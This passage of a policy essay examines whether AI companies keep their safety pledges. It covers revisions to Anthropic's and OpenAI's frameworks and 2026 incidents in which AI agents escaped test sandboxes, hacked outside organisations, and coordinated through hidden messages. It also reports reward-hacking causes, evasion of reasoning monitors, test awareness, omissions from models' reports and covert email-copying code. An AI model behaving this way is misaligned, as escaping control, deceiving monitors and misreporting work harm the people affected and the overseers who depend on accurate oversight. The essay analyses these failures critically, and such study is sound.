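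The reviewers also often couldn't tell who had the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether anyone could stop a release without top executives' agreement. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that had crossed a danger threshold.

These grades come from people who were already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one reviewer runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These have little to do with whether companies keep their promises, though they count towards a different grade from the one for safety frameworks. The reviewers relied mainly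 on public information, so they could have graded a secretive company too harshly. They also had to assume that what companies reported was true, so a dishonest company could have received too high a grade.

Most importantly, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything lasting. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are easiest to judge from the wording of their policies.

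### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic revised its rules in October 2024, making some stricter and others looser. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. But early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, and instead led to further tests. Anthropic also let six months of improvements to a model accumulate between full assessments, up from three. It retained its promise not to train or release models without adequate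 safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that the public's risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

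The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of the most powerful models protect their weights to roughly the research organisation RAND's Security Level 4. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't, though it promises ambitious research projects on security.

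An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
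| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation of most concern in models of AI races. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies, even though only one company is reckless.

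The promises to delay are also limited to very powerful models. Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but couldn't speed up research that much, would not trigger the promises to delay. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it already uses.

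Anthropic did add some obligations. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead rests heavily on the danger that competitors already pose, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. For highly capable models, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version of the report whenever the public one leaves out important information. These reviewers can publish their criticism, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) says these measures improve transparency and accountability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic dropped the promise to pause without lowering any safeguard it already had.

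The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some of them now expect Anthropic to work on safety only as far as it doesn't much disrupt its business plans. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

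Anthropic's best defence is that it never hid its right to revise the policy. It had always intended the policy to be a "living document", and it withdrew the promise openly before the promise had stopped any model. But the promise was valuable because it seemed to apply even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the danger of pausing alone. The new information by 2026 was that other companies and the US government had not followed its example as far as it might have hoped. A reasonable company could change its plans because of this, but it means that people who trusted the 2023 promise were trusting a prediction about other companies and governments, probably without knowing it.

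### What a conditional promise can achieve

A safety promise that depends on what competitors do is not necessarily worse than an unconditional one. An unconditional promise leaves a company open to losing out to a careless rival. In the invented example of two racing companies, the company that finished its tests earned 4 while the rival that cut corners earned 14. In Han and colleagues' model, the companies that did well were careful when their partner had made the same commitment and careless when it had not.

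But those companies could see whether a partner had kept its word, and they punished partners that hadn't. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which of its three situations applies, and its policy contains no penalty for a rival that cheats.

Companies can also keep conditional promises without any of them taking precautions. Suppose three companies each promise to delay a dangerous model if the other two do the same. All three keep their promises if they all delay, but also if they all go ahead. An auditor who checked only for broken promises would find none in either case.

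According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development in 2026. Both made any slowdown or pause depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither promised to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. These statements may help governments arrange a pause later, but until someone does, they don't require either company to give anything up.

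By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company respond to what its competitors do. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two rules may be more similar than they sound, because both aim to keep the remaining risk low once the model is in use.

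Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more limited. It covers a rival that develops or releases a system with high or critical capabilities and "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, but only on three conditions:

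- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is sensible because if anyone can already download a rival's model that explains how to break into a power station's computers, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to explain it. The clause concerns "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

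OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are better at preventing secrecy than at preventing a decline in standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The only obstacle would be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement. If every careful company had the same clause, the least careful company could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

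No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used the clause. The company may never need it, or may find the required public admission too embarrassing.

In the same framework, OpenAI also wrote that it would "halt further development" of any model that reached the "critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

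Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had paused some of its training in the meantime. It may well have kept to the rule, since the rule allows development to resume once the company has worked out what safeguards a critical model needs. But outsiders can't easily check, because the 2025 framework left those safeguards undefined, and OpenAI itself decided when Astra had crossed the threshold and when its protections were good enough.

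### Missing evidence and late tests

A company can also weaken a promise without rewriting it, by delivering the work late or leaving part of it out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished checking a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, which exposes it to criticism even though other companies may have done the same or worse.

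By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for models in internal use. These measures address part of the problem, although the company's own tests are not the same as tests by outsiders.

The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. In such a trial, researchers test whether people who use the model do better at a dangerous task than people who don't. These trials take longer than automated tests but probably give better evidence of whether a model would help a real criminal. xAI answered the institute's survey for an earlier edition but not for this one.

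Companies may also be disclosing less in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

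Part of the fall in the average score may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new criteria and rated some companies, including xAI, for the first time. If two companies score 60 and a newcomer scores 15, the average drops from 60 to 45 even if neither of the first two has become more secretive. The fall is therefore weak evidence that any particular company broke a promise.

### A promise that cost a contract

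In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States, and it lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. News that Anthropic had kept its commitment to limit these uses appeared within days of its new policy, which dropped another costly commitment, the promise to pause.

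Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss to keep a limit it has set, but it doesn't show how large a loss Anthropic would accept. The refusal may also have brought benefits, such as the loyalty of staff who would have objected to the terms. And the limit was narrower than Anthropic's earlier policy. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use.

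Keeping a limit on paper also doesn't ensure that customers respect it. In June 2026 journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not cross the company's limits because a person had made the final decision.

OpenAI has also adopted an expensive safety measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company's most capable training runs must now use a new monitoring system, which increases the computing power they need by about 20%. A run that would have used 100,000 chips for three months would now need about 120,000 to finish in the same time. But OpenAI adopted the system after its agents had attacked another company, so this is better evidence of how companies respond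 to an accident than of whether they keep earlier promises.

### Whether companies keep only the cheap promises

Cost explains some of this record. All 16 companies kept their promise to report what their models can do, and those reports help them sell the models. The leading companies have backed away most from their promise to pause, which could cost them more than any other. The eight states suing OpenAI cite another expensive promise that it did not keep, which was to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research.

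Companies also seem to have failed to keep some promises that would have cost them little. Wang and colleagues could not credit any company with supporting efforts to help citizens understand what AI can and can't do, although a company worth billions could easily pay for a good public course. The companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Such rewards are inexpensive, and companies that offer them have every reason to advertise them, so probably few offered them secretly.

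Neglect explains those failures better than cost does. Shah's description of AI companies as apathetic fits them well, because a promise may fail if keeping it is nobody's job, even if it would take one employee only a week. Vague wording makes neglect easier. The White House asked companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and a manager could sincerely believe the company had already done so.

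The Pentagon contract is an exception, since Anthropic kept a limit that had become expensive. That limit was specific, the customer had openly asked the company to drop it, and everyone would have noticed if the company had given in. A promise to pause if safeguards are not "adequate" has none of these features. A company can decide that its safeguards are adequate, and few outsiders will know how close the decision was. Companies therefore seem most likely to keep a costly promise when breaking it would be easy to notice, although one contract is not much evidence for a general rule.

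### Telling a correction from a retreat

Some changes to safety promises are improvements, since researchers change their minds, as Shah pointed out. So a company that weakens a promise hasn't necessarily acted badly.

The timing of a change helps somewhat in judging why a company made it. A company has much more to gain from rewriting a rule a week before a launch than from rewriting it long before it could affect the company. Anthropic's case falls in between, since it changed its promise before keeping it had become a burden, but when it expected that to happen. OpenAI began rewriting its framework around the time a model first reached the highest danger level, which looks suspicious. But it had announced in 2025 that it would update the framework before a model reached that level, and the rewrite could make its rules stricter.

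If a company is learning from research, some of its revisions should make its rules stricter. Anthropic's 2024 revision did this, and Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models in internal use. All four leading companies moved towards weaker promises about pausing, but an unconditional promise to stop can hardly become stricter, so this counts less against them.

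A company's stated reason for dropping a promise can also be tested. Anthropic says it can't promise to pause alone because its competitors might not pause. If that is the real reason, it should support rules that would bind those competitors and restore its promise once such rules exist. It has backed California's safety law, which fits the explanation. The explanation would look like an excuse if Anthropic resisted an act of Congress or an international agreement that required every frontier company to pause under the same conditions.

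The most direct evidence would come from applying the old rules to new models. Outside reviewers with access to a company's test results could check, for each release, whether its 2023 policy would have required a pause. If it never would have, dropping the promise made no practical difference. If it would have blocked a model that the company released anyway, the reviewers could ask what the company knew about the danger and how much a delay would have cost. Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its policy, so the old rules are available. The test results are harder to get, and for most models only the company has all of them.

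## What companies did after their own systems broke into outside networks in 2026

Rohin Shah expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in terrible ones, and developers to learn from the small failures. In 2026, several companies' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. The known harm was modest, so these were roughly the small failures Shah expected. The companies' responses are some of the best evidence so far on whether they fix what goes wrong.

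### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, taking actions on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI tried to keep them off the internet, but they found a way onto it. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* compares the test to an exam in which the agents went looking for the answers at another company. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

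Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real computer systems. A mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic reported the incidents on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

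Tests of Meta's and Google's models led to breaches too. In June an AI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal, and Australia heard about it only in September.

OpenAI found more cases as it reviewed its records. In September it disclosed six under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By 23 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

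The rising count suggests that OpenAI had previously missed a lot of misbehavior by its agents. It doesn't prove that they were misbehaving more often, because the company was looking harder than before.

### Warnings that OpenAI didn't follow up

Shah thought that if a system did something suspicious, someone would investigate why. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI did notice agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The leaders who handled the next warning did not know how significant this was.

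That warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, and three days later they had broken into Hugging Face.

The July repair is close to the quick fix Karnofsky feared, since it restored the service without addressing why the agents misused it. But the AI systems in Karnofsky's story also hide what they do, while OpenAI's agents had left written messages on the company's own computers. The failure was mostly poor communication between teams.

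OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have prevented the attack. They checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI did not use them in these tests. It said it had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, such as major training runs. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

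Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. So the small failures came first, as the self-interest argument predicts, but OpenAI investigated thoroughly only after its agents had attacked another company.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI responded mainly by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. It later paused more of its work and held back a model.

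| What OpenAI stopped or held back | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July attack, and signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | It resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two concerns | It restarted on 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model that got limited internet access in September | Both resumed on 1 October |
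| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Weaknesses in how well the model stayed within its instructions and reported its work | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The August measures were narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes them as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after it traced the attack to its own agents. Six days after the restart, it launched GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

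OpenAI said the changes were very expensive and delayed its research, but it gave no total cost. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the revenue the press reported in August, OpenAI would take in $15 million in about three hours.

The engineers' time was probably a larger sacrifice. Altman said in November that OpenAI had moved 25% of its product engineers to work only on safety, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Moving a quarter of these engineers, even briefly, would reduce a software company's product work enough for competitors to notice.

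No federal law required any of this, but the August pause may not have been entirely voluntary. California's law requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, including the rule about halting work on models that reach the critical level. OpenAI might have had to stop some work on Astra even without the attack on Hugging Face.

The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI was learning. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get online, and OpenAI contained the incident. Although the breach was apparently much smaller than July's, OpenAI stopped a wider range of work. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. But the repairs made in August had not been enough, since a model got online only weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

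### Whether the repairs reached the cause

OpenAI looked for reasons for its agents' behavior. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some agents tried increasingly risky ways to find the answers instead of giving up. Their training may have encouraged this, because complex cheating had become more common during one training run and had sometimes earned rewards.

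OpenAI responded by rewarding models that point out a broken task, ask for help or stop safely. It also began training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Both changes address causes of the July attack, so they fit Shah's prediction that developers would do more than work around a failure.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work. In the first results OpenAI reported, Astra never tried to reach those targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried in 56% of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards.

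However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI greatly expanded its use of those monitors after July, so one of its main fixes may become less reliable as its models improve. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions, but he doubts this will last.

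A fall in reported attacks next year would therefore be as hard to interpret as Karnofsky's chart of disappearing incidents. To interpret it, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the models' stated reasoning.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports, such as a missing file it needed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI made these omissions rarer by adding instructions to its programming tool, and was still investigating them after the release.

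GPT-6.2 Astra was worse at reporting honestly than the model customers already had, though it may well be an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had set a numerical standard for honest reporting when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could now check whether the new model met it.

OpenAI's security also remained imperfect. Before it resumed training in October, it set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for such flaws before resuming training, though it found many.

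Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

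A safety fix can also create a new problem. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to someone with no right to see them. The agent never ran the programs. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It disclosed this case within a few weeks, though, after taking months to find and report some earlier ones.

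### What Anthropic and Meta did

Anthropic had taken some expensive steps before anyone attacked Hugging Face. In February it threw away three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model had learned to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the sets of tasks models practise on) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and removed those environments until its staff had fixed them.

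Early that month the company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, so these changes were not a response to the July attack.

Work a company does before an embarrassing accident is better evidence of foresight than work it does afterwards. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve its security. It thought its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it had more to protect than a year earlier.

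The work still overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models. After the incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests by outsiders on unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August the tests had resumed with new safeguards. Most of the training had also resumed, but a person still had to check some of the environments.

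Anthropic also tested its theory of the cause by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

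Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay in September while suggesting that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. His position is close to the optimistic view that each company can decide for itself when to wait. That view depends on companies judging their own models correctly, which OpenAI failed to do when it resumed its tests in July.

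### Calls to slow down together

Other industry figures thought separate decisions were not enough. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

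On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Next would come industry coordination, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

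Evaluators are much easier for a company to accept than a joint slowdown, because they can improve safety without making it slower than its rivals. By late November there was still little sign of a slowdown. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on 9 November, Google from 10 November and OpenAI on 17 November. Alibaba released one on 16 November. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same prices, 20% lower than those of the models they replaced.

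OpenAI stopped important work twice, so the Hindustan Times is unfair to it when it complains that AI companies call for slower development but never seem to follow through. The complaint does reasonably describe the companies' attempt to act together. Fudenberg and Koh's models help explain why, since a company that would gladly stop if its rivals did may keep going when it can't verify that they have.

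OpenAI also continued to release models with dangerous abilities after the incidents. By 27 October, less than four weeks after it resumed training, it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI evidently decided to respond with stronger safeguards rather than fewer releases.

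### Whether the evaluators arrived

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But both companies at first sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

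Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by 8 October. It told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to its internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms.

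| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
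| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need other evidence to publish the claim. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

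Mowshowitz is pleased with the evaluators OpenAI chose, but he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which were weaker than that pledge. It also called the agreements a first phase, so it may still provide the access Altman promised.

In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but one of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators who depend on frank conversations could learn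 less than their contracts allow.

Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker than its agreement with METR. SecureBio, which reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties.

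Clubic reports that Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Shah had said that bank supervision was almost exactly what he wanted for AI. But bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

### Why the companies acted

Lost sales explain little of the response. OpenAI's revenue appears to have grown after the attack, and investors remained interested. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, somewhat less than it had reportedly sought in September but far above its valuation in March.

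Fear of a new federal law probably explains part of OpenAI's response. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack, so the company had reason to show that it was taking the attack seriously. OpenAI also told policymakers in September that they had limited time to establish lasting safeguards, and it had already asked for mandatory national rules. It may have feared a badly designed law while still wanting one that also bound its rivals.

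But fear of Congress alone doesn't explain when companies slowed down. OpenAI paused its training in August and September, when Congress seemed unlikely to act. The threat of regulation became much stronger after the November elections, and two weeks later OpenAI released its most capable model. The threat seems to explain the agreements with evaluators better than it explains the pauses, because the evaluators were part of a promise the companies had made at the White House.

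Existing law may have mattered as much as the prospect of new law. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of testing a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hiding information from the public. Altman rejected that description. Two days after California sued, Arizona announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had allegedly entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026).

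These cases came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen similar ones in July. Legal fears are a less convincing reason for OpenAI to publish a detailed account of its mistakes, since its opponents could use it in court.

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Amodei published his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Altman has said that a member of his security team, who had never seen anything like the July attack, told him how serious it was. People who build these systems may want to make them safer even when moving faster could make their employer more money.

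OpenAI also had a direct interest in repairing its systems, because its agents had taken control of some of its own computers. A company that can't trust the computers it trains models on has a serious business problem, even if no one else is harmed. OpenAI therefore probably bore a much larger share of the harm in July than it would in most attacks on outsiders. Its response is weaker evidence of what it would do if criminals used one of its models to shut down a hospital without affecting OpenAI's own computers.

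## Whether the AI industry can police itself

After the break-ins of 2026, each company mainly repaired its own systems. For the industry to police itself, companies would also have to check each other's repairs and act when those fell short. The history of other industries suggests that self-policing is more likely to work when companies are few and share a reputation, when others can observe them, when rule-breakers face a penalty, and when the government might step in. The frontier AI industry meets some of these conditions much better than others.

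### A small group with close followers

Only a few American companies lead the AI industry. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI does not and no start-up does, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Many other developers would be left out of the industry's self-policing. Chinese companies in particular release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's filters. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by only 4 to 6. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

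A company with a short lead gives up a larger share of it by waiting. Three extra months of testing would use up a fifth of a 15-month lead, but 60% of a five-month lead. Waiting may also achieve less when the lead is short. A company might hold back a model for eight months because criminals could use it to break into hospital computers, but a foreign developer might release a similar model in the fifth month. Competitors' releases matter less for dangers that arise inside a company. If OpenAI waits until it can contain its agents, they are less likely to attack anyone, whatever Chinese developers do in the meantime.

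The followers owe some of their speed to distillation, in which a developer sends many requests to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. Nobody can distil a model they can't use, so a company that first releases a model only to trusted customers might also slow its followers. But if three American companies have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them. The American companies would have to restrict access together, which antitrust law may forbid.

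### A reputation that only some people treat as shared

Legislators treat AI companies as a group, much as the public treated chemical companies after Bhopal. Legislators responded to the attack on Hugging Face with bills that would apply to OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI.

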